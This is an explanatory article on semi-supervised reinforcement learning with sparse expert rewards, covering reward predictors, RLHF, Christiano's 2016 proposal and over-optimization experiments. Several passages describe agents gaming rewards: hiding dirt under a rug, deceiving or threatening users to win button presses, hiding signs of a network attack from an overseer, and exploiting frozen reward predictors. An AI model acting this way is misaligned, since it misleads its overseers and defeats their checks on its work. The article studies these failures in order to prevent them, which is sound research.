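# Semi-supervised reinforcement learning with sparse expert rewards

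## Reinforcement learning when most episodes go unscored

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behavior to get higher scores. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees the score for only a few of its attempts. The other attempts count equally toward its performance, but it has to learn from them with no score or with a substitute that is easier to obtain.

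Episodes often go unscored because judging them well takes too much of an expert's time. A program can determine the winner of a chess game at once, but it takes a doctor to decide whether a summary of a patient's record leaves out something important, and no hospital has enough doctors to read every summary that a training run produces. In other cases, the reward is hard to measure. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot whose reward depends on the unknown positions of objects, or on the emotional state of its user.

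### The cleaning robot as a decision process

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a fictional robot that cleans an office. Its owner wants an office they would still be happy with after inspecting it closely for several hours. Nobody has time for that every morning, so suppose an expert inspects the office in full only occasionally, and on other mornings someone at most glances at the floor for visible dirt. The expert's score is the *true reward*, which training should increase. The glance gives a *proxy reward*, a quick score that stands in for the true one but can diverge from it. For example, a robot that threw away somebody's phone could still get a high proxy reward for leaving the floor spotless.

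An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, here a night's cleaning. It is a *labeled episode* if the expert inspects that night's work and an *unlabeled episode* otherwise. How well the robot cleans on an unlabeled night still counts, but the robot never learns the score. A *query* is a request for an inspection, and the *label budget* is the number of inspections the owner can afford.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the version with episodes of fixed length as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, H, P, r)$:

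- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position, the objects around it and the charge in its battery.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, such as driving forward, vacuuming or picking up a wrapper.
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.
- $P$ holds the transition probabilities. $P_h(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Pushing a chair usually moves it and occasionally tips it over.
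- $r$ is the reward function, which assigns a number $r_h(s, a)$ to taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The robot's *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* $R$ is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but an episode of fixed length does not need one. The robot tries to learn the policy with the highest expected return, and its *regret* is the total reward it loses during learning compared with the best policy. The expert gives one number for the whole night, so the robot sees at most the return, not the separate rewards.

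As *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out, the standard framework assumes that the agent always observes its rewards. Chen and colleagues go further and assume that the learner knows the whole reward function in advance, though they add that theorists can often relax this. Assuming that rewards are always observed is harmless in a video game, but for the cleaning robot it ignores the expense of obtaining them.

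### The hole in the update

To see what goes wrong without a score, it helps to look at how an agent learns from one. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable parameters of the policy, typically the weights of a neural network, and let $\tau$ be the record of one night, all its states and actions in order. The probability of that record is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\, P_h(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h),$$

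where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that popularized reinforcement learning for language models, change $\theta$ so that records with high returns become more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the update in several forms. For a batch of $B$ episodes, a simple one is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} (R_i - b)\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,h}\mid s_{i,h}).$$

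The inner sum is the direction to move the parameters to make the actions of night $i$ more likely. It is multiplied by that night's return minus a baseline $b$, usually an average return. This difference estimates the *advantage*, how much better the night went than the average from the same starting point. The update makes the night's actions more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. The constant $\alpha$ sets the step size. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected direction.

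The robot can compute the inner sum for every night because it has a record of what it saw and did. It does not need to know $P$, since the physics of the office do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out of the gradient. Only $R_i$ has to come from the expert, so on an uninspected night the robot has a direction from the inner sum but no $R_i$ to multiply it by.

Suppose the robot works for 100 nights and the expert inspects five of them, chosen at random. If the robot drops the other 95, the update stays correct on average, but a mean over five nights has twenty times the variance of a mean over 100, so its typical error is about four and a half times as large. The robot could instead score each uninspected night as zero. If inspection scores range from 0 to 1 and the baseline is 0.6, each uninspected night then has an advantage of −0.6, and the update makes its actions less likely no matter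 how well the robot cleaned. When nights are chosen at random, these errors cancel in the long run and only add noise. But if the robot's behavior affects its chance of inspection, they no longer cancel, and the update increases the expected product of the true reward and the chance of inspection, which rewards the robot for getting its good nights inspected.

The remaining option is to estimate the missing rewards. The estimate can come from a check that takes little effort or from a *reward predictor*, a model that learns from the labeled episodes to estimate the true reward. A model's estimate is called a *pseudo-label* when training treats it as a real label. All hundred nights now contribute to training, but any systematic error in the estimates also biases the direction of learning.

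### Sparse, delayed and unseen rewards

Readers of this literature meet several kinds of scarce reward, and the names overlap.

A reward is *sparse* when the agent always sees it but it is nearly always zero or uninformative. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) gives the example of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the only rewards in the first room are 100 points for picking up a key and 300 for leaving. Every other step earns nothing, and the agent correctly sees a reward of zero. The hard part is finding the key by chance.

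A *delayed* reward arrives after the action that earned it. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes two kinds. In chess, individual moves are hard to value, so designers score the result of the game and the learner has to work out which moves deserve credit. In other tasks, every step has a well-defined reward that reaches the agent some steps late, which usually slows learning without changing how good the final policy is.

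An *unseen* reward counts, but the agent isn't shown it. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, mark it with the symbol ⊥ in place of a number. When rewards are sparse, the agent mostly sees 0, which is evidence that its action earned nothing, whereas ⊥ is no evidence about the reward. Parisi and colleagues stress that the difficulty can persist even when the visible rewards are frequent and informative, because the few unseen ones may decide which policy is best. An unseen reward also differs from a hidden state. A robot with a dirty camera can't tell where it is, but one with a perfect camera and no inspector knows where it is and lacks only a score. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) draws this distinction between the older theory of partially observable states and monitored decision processes, a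 recent framework for rewards that the agent only sometimes observes.

Papers differ in how they use "sparse" and "delayed." *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* allows "sparse" as another name for the kind of delay found in chess. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise calls the rewards from human feedback sparse because they come only at the end of a text. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) distinguishes the two terms, reserving "delayed" for rewards that arrive only when the episode ends. The choice of word matters less than the remedy it suggests. Spreading a final score over the steps that led to it helps with delay, but an unlabeled episode has no final score to spread. Encouraging the agent to explore helps with sparsity, but a robot that learns to clean the office perfectly through exploration can still receive ⊥. The cleaning robot's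 reward is both delayed and mostly unseen, because the robot receives a score only at the end of the night, and only on a few nights.

### Where language models get their rewards

Much of the recent work concerns language models, which fit a simplified version of the same framework. The state is a prompt and the action is the model's entire response. Lambert explains that a prompt and its response make a complete episode, and that the response does not determine the next prompt, so the horizon is usually a single step. Multi-turn conversations and agents that use tools have longer horizons.

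A reward predictor that scores the outputs of a language model goes by the name of *reward model*. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out the general plan of learning a reward function from a user's feedback. The common kind learns from comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. If the model gives the responses scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that the person prefers the first at

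$$\Pr(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

and training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding ten points to every response changes nothing, so the scale has no natural zero, and one cannot simply average such a score with an expert's grade without first putting the two on a common scale.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an agent against a reward model of this sort. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught agents Atari games and simulated locomotion from people's choices between short clips of behavior, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. For language models, Lambert describes three stages: teaching the model to follow instructions, fitting a reward model to human comparisons,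 and updating the language model on the reward model's scores for its responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In the last stage only the reward model scores the responses, so every episode is unlabeled and relies on a proxy reward. If this training continues long enough, it leads to *over-optimization*, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

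Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with a program. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes the simplest case as $R(y, y^*) = \mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*]$, which is 1 if the response $y$ matches the reference answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20 and earns 1 for a final answer of 77. For code, the program runs tests. The method also needs the scores for each prompt to vary. If the sampled responses are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Lambert reports that many teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time.

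Whether such a check is a true reward or a proxy depends on what the trainer wants. *Soft-SVeRL* describes exact checks as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the policy, while *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classes them as proxy rewards, along with reward models and language-model judges. Both descriptions can hold. In Lambert's coding example, the tests for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers check its output for 0, 1 and 10, so a function that only looked up those three values would pass. The tests are therefore a proxy, though a good one, for a trainer who wants a working function, whereas matching the number 77 is the true reward if the trainer wants only that number.

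The larger limit on verifiable rewards is that they only work for tasks a program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. Even in mathematics, a trainer may have far more problems than reference answers. Episodes on the problems without answers are then unlabeled, like the robot's uninspected nights.

### Why ordinary semi-supervised learning does not carry over

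Machine learning already has many methods for dealing with scarce labels. In ordinary semi-supervised learning, the learner might have a thousand labeled photographs and a million unlabeled ones, and it uses the million to improve on what it learned from the thousand. Many of these methods assume that both sets come from the same source and that the learner's predictions don't affect which photographs it receives.

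An agent that is still collecting experience has no fixed dataset. The formula for $p_\theta(\tau)$ includes the policy, so each change to $\theta$ changes which episodes come next. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that agents may violate the usual assumption that data are drawn independently from one distribution. The problem is acute for policy-gradient training of language models because, as Lambert notes, it uses recently generated samples instead of storing old ones.

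Suppose the expert inspects five of the cleaning robot's early nights, while it is still clumsy, and the reward predictor learns that less visible dirt means a higher score. The rule holds on those nights because the robot can so far make dirt disappear only by vacuuming. Training then favors anything that reduces visible dirt, and one night the robot pushes some under a rug. No labeled episode contains this behavior, but the predictor scores it highly. The update makes it more common, and soon most nights are of a kind the expert has never inspected. In reinforcement learning, an overestimate leads the policy to produce more episodes like the one overestimated, whereas a classifier's mistake about one photograph does not bring in more photographs like it. An underestimate steers the policy away from the episodes that would have corrected it.

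Labels also carry less information here than in image captioning. A caption gives the right answer for its photograph, while an expert's score of 0.7 rates what the robot did that night without showing what would have been better. An unlabeled night, however, contains more information than an uncaptioned photograph. It records the full sequence of the robot's actions and how the office changed in response, which is direct evidence about $P$ even when $R$ is missing.

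Training on a stored collection of past episodes makes the data fixed again, so some of the older semi-supervised methods become usable. Some mismatch remains, however. Chen and colleagues list limited coverage, and the gap between the stored data and the policy being trained, among the basic difficulties of learning this way. With fresh data, the mismatch recurs at every update, so labels from early nights become less useful as the robot improves, and the owner has to decide when to label episodes as well as how many to label.

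## The 2016 proposal for semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the problem of mostly unseen rewards in a May 2016 essay, *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. Amodei and colleagues, including Christiano, drew heavily on it that year in their discussion of scalable oversight, their term for cases where a designer knows the right objective, or can at least consult somebody who does, but lacks the resources to check the agent against it often. They worry that an agent trained on a few such checks will extrapolate badly from them.

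Part of the difficulty is that feedback on an agent's behavior is hard to reuse. In a related essay on Arbital, *Efficient feedback*, Christiano uses the example of a question-answering system. If people write model answers, those answers can train any number of systems. If people instead score a system's own answers, the system can find good answers that no person would have written, but people have to keep scoring because the answers change as the system trains and differ from those of the next system.

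### Random labels, requested labels and what they cost

The proposal allows for different ways of choosing which episodes get a label. The random setting labels episodes by chance, perhaps one in a hundred of the cleaning robot's nights. In the active setting, the agent can request the reward for whichever episode it would learn most from, but must limit both its requests and its total training time. Amodei and colleagues find the active setting more interesting. They also allow mixtures of the two, and labels on single time steps as well as whole episodes.

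Unlabeled episodes have to count toward performance, because otherwise a robot that cleaned only on inspection nights would get a perfect result.

The baseline is to ignore the unlabeled episodes, which Amodei and colleagues expect to make learning very slow. They want a method that also learns from those episodes, ideally almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode were labeled.

To compare methods, Christiano suggested a single cost, $N + 1000F$, where $N$ is the number of episodes and $F$ is the number of labeled ones. One look at the true reward then costs as much as a thousand episodes. Suppose an ordinary algorithm learns a task from 10,000 labeled episodes, and a semi-supervised one needs twice as many episodes but labels for only 1% of them:

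| Method | Episodes $N$ | Labels $F$ | Cost $N + 1000F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every episode | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,010,000 |
| Label 1% at random, ignore the rest | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 11,000,000 |
| Label 1%, learn from the rest as well | 20,000 | 200 | 220,000 |

The semi-supervised method costs about 1/45 as much as full labeling. The baseline in the middle row saves nothing because it still needs 10,000 labels and must run a million episodes to collect them.

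The weight of 1,000 is only an example. With a weight of 2, the semi-supervised method would still have a lower weighted total than full labeling, at 20,400 against 30,000. With the original weight, it could run for 9.81 million episodes on its 200 labels before its total matched that of full labeling. That many episodes would be fine in a fast simulator but impractical for a robot that cleans one office a night, so the weight has to reflect the time and resources an episode takes in the given task.

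### What an unlabeled episode is good for

Amodei and colleagues suggested four kinds of method. The simplest, supervised reward learning, uses a reward predictor to fill in the missing scores and gives its estimates less weight than real scores because they are less certain. The group thought this feasible because many policy-gradient methods already train a similar network, which predicts returns and serves as the baseline $b$ in the update. Errors in a reward predictor do more harm, however, because unlike errors in a baseline, they can bias learning.

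In active reward learning, the agent also chooses what to have labeled. In a shooting game, it might learn to pick out striking events and ask how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up, then ask again about a bigger ship. Those two answers could reveal much of the scoring system, while two random frames would probably show nothing happening. Later algorithms explicitly penalize such requests. The reward predictor can also learn from the unlabeled episodes, using ordinary semi-supervised learning methods.

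The remaining two methods use unlabeled episodes to learn how the world behaves. Both rely on the Bellman equation, which, leaving out the step number, is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the highest expected total reward the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is the immediate reward $r(s,a)$ plus the value of the next state $s'$. An unlabeled episode lacks $r(s,a)$ but includes $s'$, so it still helps estimate the second term.

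Suppose that pushing a chair tips it over 10% of the time, and that the cleaning robot pushes one chair a night. The robot's estimate of the tipping rate has a typical error of about 13 percentage points if it uses only five inspected nights, and 3 points if it uses all 100 nights. Unsupervised value iteration uses the extra transitions directly in updates based on the equation. Unsupervised model learning uses them to build a model of $P$, so the robot can plan by simulating nights. Neither method supplies the reward, because how often chairs tip over doesn't show whether the owner minds.

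Amodei and colleagues also describe two routes to scalable oversight that don't depend on labeling episodes. In distant supervision, people give the system aggregate information about its decisions, such as that its sentences should contain at least one noun on average, or rules that each generate many unreliable labels. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and delegates the details to sub-agents, rewarding each one for completing its part. The sub-agents get frequent rewards even if the top-level agent rarely does. But a sub-agent may raise its own reward without serving the top-level agent's goal, so the original problem can recur between the top-level agent and its sub-agents.

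### Button presses as evidence

So far the proposal is a way to save on labels. Christiano also thought it could make agents safer. Consider an agent whose user presses a button whenever they are satisfied with its work. If the number of presses is the reward, then deceiving the user, threatening them or taking the button away from them are all good strategies for an agent capable of them. Christiano's alternative is to keep the button but make the true reward a thorough evaluation, carried out on only a few episodes. The reasoning then goes as follows:

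1. The agent's performance is its true reward over all episodes, and the true reward is the result of the thorough evaluation.
2. The agent rarely sees that evaluation, but it sees the button all the time.
3. Normally, a press goes with a good evaluation. Presses therefore help the agent work out how well it did on unlabeled episodes.
4. A press obtained by trickery or force does not go with a good evaluation. It adds nothing to the true reward, and it makes the button a worse guide.
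5. The agent therefore gains nothing by trickery. It does gain from keeping the user well informed, because an informed user's reactions are a better guide to the evaluation.

Amodei and colleagues apply this to a robot that could hide a mess under the rug. If it did, the owner's pleased reaction would no longer match the real reward, so the robot would avoid hiding things. They also imagine the robot finding its own series of guides that take less effort to evaluate. It could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" approximates a detailed evaluation well, and later that a check for visible dirt, which takes even less effort, is still useful. It would also have to learn when to trust each guide.

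To stop using tricks, the agent has to learn that presses obtained by trickery are worthless, which requires labels on some of the episodes in which it used a trick. If 1% of nights are labeled at random, the robot could hide dirt under the rug on 69 nights before there was an even chance that the expert had inspected one of them, and on about 300 before the chance reached 95%. Until the expert inspects one of those nights, training can keep reinforcing the hiding.

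Openness is harder to get, because the learning algorithm would have to give the agent credit for making its later feedback more informative. The policy-gradient update credits a night's actions with that night's return, but clearer feedback helps only in later updates. An agent that planned around its own future learning could take that benefit into account, but an ordinary policy-gradient learner would not. Ordinary training can still reinforce communication that improves the score within the same episode, as when a robot asks whose phone is on the floor before throwing it out.

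### When the careful judgment is wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, mathematically tested the idea of reward as evidence. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes a possibly corrupted value $\hat{R}(s)$. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

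They consider an ideal agent that tries to maximize the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence, much as Christiano's argument requires. This agent can still fail almost completely. They construct tasks with at most two corrupt states and plenty of good ones, in which the agent's worst-case average regret per step approaches $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, it loses 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. It fails because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If showering really is wonderful, the robot observes what it would observe if the shower had broken its sensor, so it behaves the same in both cases.

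The agent can avoid this failure if it can learn about a state from other states. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one state known to be free of corruption or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the largest number of states that might be corrupt. With more than $2q$ observations, a majority vote always gives the right answer. They argue that semi-supervised reinforcement learning can meet the condition in practice, because a supervisor can evaluate any situation once the robot is back in the lab and its sensors are working.

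This is good support for Christiano's argument where the danger is a faulty sensor, but it does not show that a few labels are enough. The theorem lets the agent observe the reward of a randomly chosen state at every step, unless that reward is hidden from where it stands, and it has to learn about every state. The proof bounds the expected learning time by

$$4D\,|\mathcal{A}|^{2D}\,|\mathcal{S}|^3$$

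steps, where $D$ is the longest expected trip between any two states by the fastest route. For a tiny world with ten states, four actions and $D = 5$, that is about 21 billion steps. The bound assumes an agent that wanders at random, so a sensible one should do much better.

The result also depends on the supervisor being right. If the supervisor never looks under the rug, evaluations made in the lab, the kitchen and the hallway will all wrongly rate the office as clean, and a majority vote won't correct the mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say errors of judgment probably need different assumptions from sensory errors.

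Christiano treats the security of the evaluation as a separate and harder problem than its cost. The overseer, whoever judges the agent's actions, can inspect a proposed action before the agent carries it out, but this does not stop attacks the overseer fails to recognize. In one of his examples, an agent defends a computer network and gets a high reward when the owner sees no sign of an attack. An agent that hides the signs gets the same reward as one that stops the attack. Rare, expensive inspections help only if the inspector can see something that the owner cannot.

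The agent can also exploit a flaw in the evaluation without intending to deceive anyone. As one participant in a discussion of Christiano's work pointed out, training reinforces whatever earns a high reward. If the agent's reasoning about some unrelated subject happens to trigger such a flaw, training will make that reasoning more common, and an overseer looking for signs of a planned attack will find none. Making the true reward rare helps with this only by freeing time to improve each evaluation.

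### Can it compete with ordinary reinforcement learning?

Christiano wanted safety methods to be competitive, meaning that developers who used them would not have much weaker or more expensive systems than everybody else. In the same discussion, the participant asked how this could work if the overseer cost far more to run than other people's reward functions. Christiano replied that it works only if the overseer makes few enough evaluations. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the policy, it has to evaluate fewer than a tenth of the policy's runs.

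As in Christiano's cost measure, if an episode costs 1 to run and $k$ to judge, and the overseer judges a fraction $f$ of episodes, the average cost per episode is $1 + kf$. With $k = 10$ and $f = 1/10$, judging doubles the average cost. In the earlier example, where $k = 1{,}000$ and $f = 1\%$, the average is 11, compared with 1,001 if the overseer judged every episode. Christiano added that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well it works.

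The participant then asked whether he expected the semi-supervised version to perform as well as the standard one, and gave a reason for doubt. An agent with a simple reward function might build an accurate model of it and search through many actions for one that scores well. If the overseer takes ten times as much computation to run as the agent, the agent can hold only a rough model of the overseer's judgment and can test fewer actions against it. Another reader worried that a few evaluations may not contain enough information to determine the true reward.

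Christiano's arithmetic doesn't answer either objection, because it sets how much weight to give to judging an episode but doesn't show how many extra episodes the agent will need or whether it will reach the same level of skill. The formula $N + 1000F$ does count extra episodes, but it compares methods fairly only if they end up performing equally well.

Proxies could supply part of the missing information. Christiano has suggested treating them as hints, which the learner relies on heavily at first and less as training goes on, while the true reward still defines success. Whether this is enough depends on the task and on how well a few true rewards can show where the hints are wrong.

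### The proposed experiments, and what people ran

Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with very simple control tasks, such as cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) or swinging up a pendulum. The experiment would test whether an agent that sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes can learn nearly as quickly as one that sees it on every episode. The researchers thought this was quite likely because the rewards in such tasks are so simple. Atari games would come next, then a task with a more complicated reward, such as robot locomotion or industrial control, perhaps with a person supplying the rewards directly.

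The Atari proposal is the most useful for safety. The agent always sees the score on the screen but gets the real reward only a few times, so it should learn to read the display. The experimenter can then give it a way to change the displayed score without changing the real one. Suppose one move adds 1,000 points to the display and nothing to the real score. An agent trained on the display will keep making that move. An agent that has seen its real reward after the move a few times can learn to ignore the display in those cases and still rely on it in the rest of the game. Because the experimenter knows the real score throughout, this setup can show whether the argument about button presses fails.

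The 2016 proposal also included milder versions, in which the agent might have to pause the game to see its score or learn that certain sounds usually go with points.

The pendulum idea led to at least one software environment. *OpenAI Pendulum-v0*, a page about Gym, OpenAI's collection of standard test environments, lists SemiSupervisedPendulumRandom-v0 but gives no results for it. The first algorithm called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, addressed a different case, in which the reward is available in some settings and missing in others.

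The large experiment closest to the Atari and locomotion proposals was the 2017 work on human preferences by Christiano and colleagues, which showed that agents can learn a lot from a small amount of human judgment. But these agents learned from comparisons and never saw the true reward of an episode, so the experiment did not test the setting Christiano had described a year earlier. It also did not include a score that the agent could tamper with.

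Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) built something closer to the tampering test. They cited the 2016 paper as part of a turn toward experiments in AI safety and published nine small grid worlds, each with a reward function for the agent to maximize and a separate performance function that measures what the designer wanted. An agent can score well on one and badly on the other, as in the game with the altered display. But the agent in these worlds learns from the ordinary reward and never sees the performance score. To run the 2016 test, a researcher would have to reveal that score to the agent on a few episodes and see whether it changed its behavior on the rest.

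## Predicting the missing rewards from a few scored episodes

Supervised reward learning, in which a reward predictor fills in the missing scores, had worked on a real robot before the 2016 proposal. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a robot hand to pick up a box filled with metal bars. They had no reliable formula for a good grasp, so an expert watched a few attempts and rated each between −1,000 and 1,000. The robot made 150 attempts in each of three trials, and the expert rated 6 in the first, 12 in the second and 27 in the third. The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials, although a thumb joint failed during the third and it had to find a new grip.

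### The loop

The method repeats a short cycle:

1. The agent runs its current policy and stores the episodes.
2. The expert labels a few of them.
3. A supervised learning algorithm fits the predictor to the labels collected so far.
4. The predictor scores the unlabeled episodes.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, treating the predicted scores as rewards.
6. The new policy produces new episodes, and the cycle starts again.

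The expert only has to judge attempts, whereas inverse reinforcement learning would require the expert to demonstrate a good one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes reward modeling as learning what to achieve separately from learning how to achieve it, which lets a developer switch to a more capable learning algorithm later.

The cycle has to repeat because the predictor and the policy depend on each other. As Daniel and colleagues point out, a policy's early attempts are mostly bad, so a predictor fitted only to those has few good examples to learn from. But the policy needs a decent predictor before it can produce good attempts.

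### Scores and comparisons

If the expert gives numbers, fitting the predictor is a regression problem. Let $D$ be the set of labeled episodes and $\phi$ the predictor's parameters. The usual loss is the mean squared error,

$$L_{\text{score}}(\phi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\left(\hat R_\phi(\tau_i) - R_i\right)^2,$$

where $\hat R_\phi(\tau_i)$ is the predicted reward for episode $i$ and $R_i$ is the expert's score. Daniel and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a form of regression that gives each prediction a variance, which grows as an attempt becomes less like the rated ones. Their predictor looked only at the forces on the fingertips, which helps explain how it could learn from so few ratings. With no further ratings, it also taught the robot to grasp a wooden pestle.

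If the expert compares two clips instead, the predictor has to explain the choice. Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards in each clip and put the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. This gives the predicted probability $\hat P$ that the person prefers the first clip, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{comp}}(\phi) = -\sum \left[\mu \log \hat P + (1-\mu)\log(1-\hat P)\right],$$

where the sum runs over the comparisons and $\mu$ is 1 if the person preferred the first clip, 0 if they preferred the second and ½ for a tie. If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted chance of choosing the first clip is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person does choose it and 1.31 if not. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless click could not distort the fit too much.

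The two groups disagreed about whether ratings or comparisons are better labels. Daniel and colleagues preferred ratings because a choice between two attempts conveys at most one bit of information, while older psychology experiments suggested that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits in a single judgment. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. They also tested numerical labels without human error, by fitting a predictor to the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons still worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to fit. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

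### One prediction per step or per episode

Daniel and colleagues predicted one number for each attempt, whereas Christiano and colleagues predicted a reward for every step. Step-by-step predictions help the policy learn because each reward comes right after the action that earned it. But a label for a whole episode gives only the total reward. If the expert gives the cleaning robot 0.7 for the night, many ways of dividing 0.7 among its actions fit the label equally well.

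Short clips narrow the possibilities. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, which took people three to five seconds to compare. With single frames, they would have needed many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. But a short clip can leave out what a person needs to judge it. In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because the clips were confusing.

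For language models, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score the final answer, from process reward models, which also score the steps leading to it.

### What a few hundred comparisons could teach

The 2017 experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The experimenters knew the true reward in all of them, so they could measure how much performance the agent lost by learning from comparisons rather than from that reward.

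On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge did slightly better than those trained with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the predictor gave credit to behavior that usually leads to a high reward, which made the task easier to learn.

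Atari was harder. The agents trained with 5,500 human comparisons, each between two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 of about 50 million steps, or 0.55%. With simulated labels, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but never caught up with it on Breakout or Space Invaders. Agents trained with human labels often performed about as well as agents trained with 40% fewer simulated labels. That comparison is rough because the researchers ran each task only once with human labels.

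They also taught behavior for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, so cutting the number of labels further would save little. If a doctor did the judging, labor would cost far more than computing.

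### Why a predictor goes out of date

The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. An untrained Pong player misses the ball constantly and rarely beats its opponent, so the predictor probably learned from the early clips that losing points is bad but learned very little about winning them.

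Christiano and colleagues blame the change in the situations the agent visits as it learns. The average predicted reward under a policy with parameters $\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\hat R] = \mathbb{E}_\theta[R] + \mathbb{E}_\theta[\hat R - R].$$

Training raises the left side by increasing the true reward, which is the first term on the right, or by finding episodes that the predictor overrates, which increases the second term. Fitting the predictor keeps its errors small only on episodes like those in the labeled data.

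Suppose the cleaning robot at first pushes dirt under the rug on one night in 10,000, and the predictor overrates those nights by 0.9. These errors add only 0.000081 to the predictor's mean squared error, and a sample of 100 labeled nights has about a 1% chance of including such a night. If training makes the robot push dirt under the rug on half of all nights, the same overrating adds 0.405, even though the predictor hasn't changed.

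The full method therefore kept collecting labels throughout training, though at a falling rate. On the robotics tasks, the rate halved by 2 million steps and halved again by 6 million. On Atari, the predictor trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that older labels would not outweigh newer ones.

Training a new agent on a frozen reward predictor is risky without new labels, even if the predictor was fitted to a whole training run, including skilled play, and worked well for the original agent. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They took predictors from successful runs with 6,800 simulated comparisons, froze them and used them to train new agents from scratch. Performance was much worse than in the original runs in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found loopholes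 that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed, a clear case of over-optimization.

Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation of the learned reward when labeling continued during training, because the annotator could mark a trick down once it became common. But in most of these runs the annotator was a program with access to the true score, so tricks could not make it give wrong labels.

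### When the predictor is guessing

Language-model training usually fits a reward model once to a fixed set of comparisons, the same arrangement that failed on Pong. If no new labels are coming, it helps to know which of its predictions are likely to be wrong.

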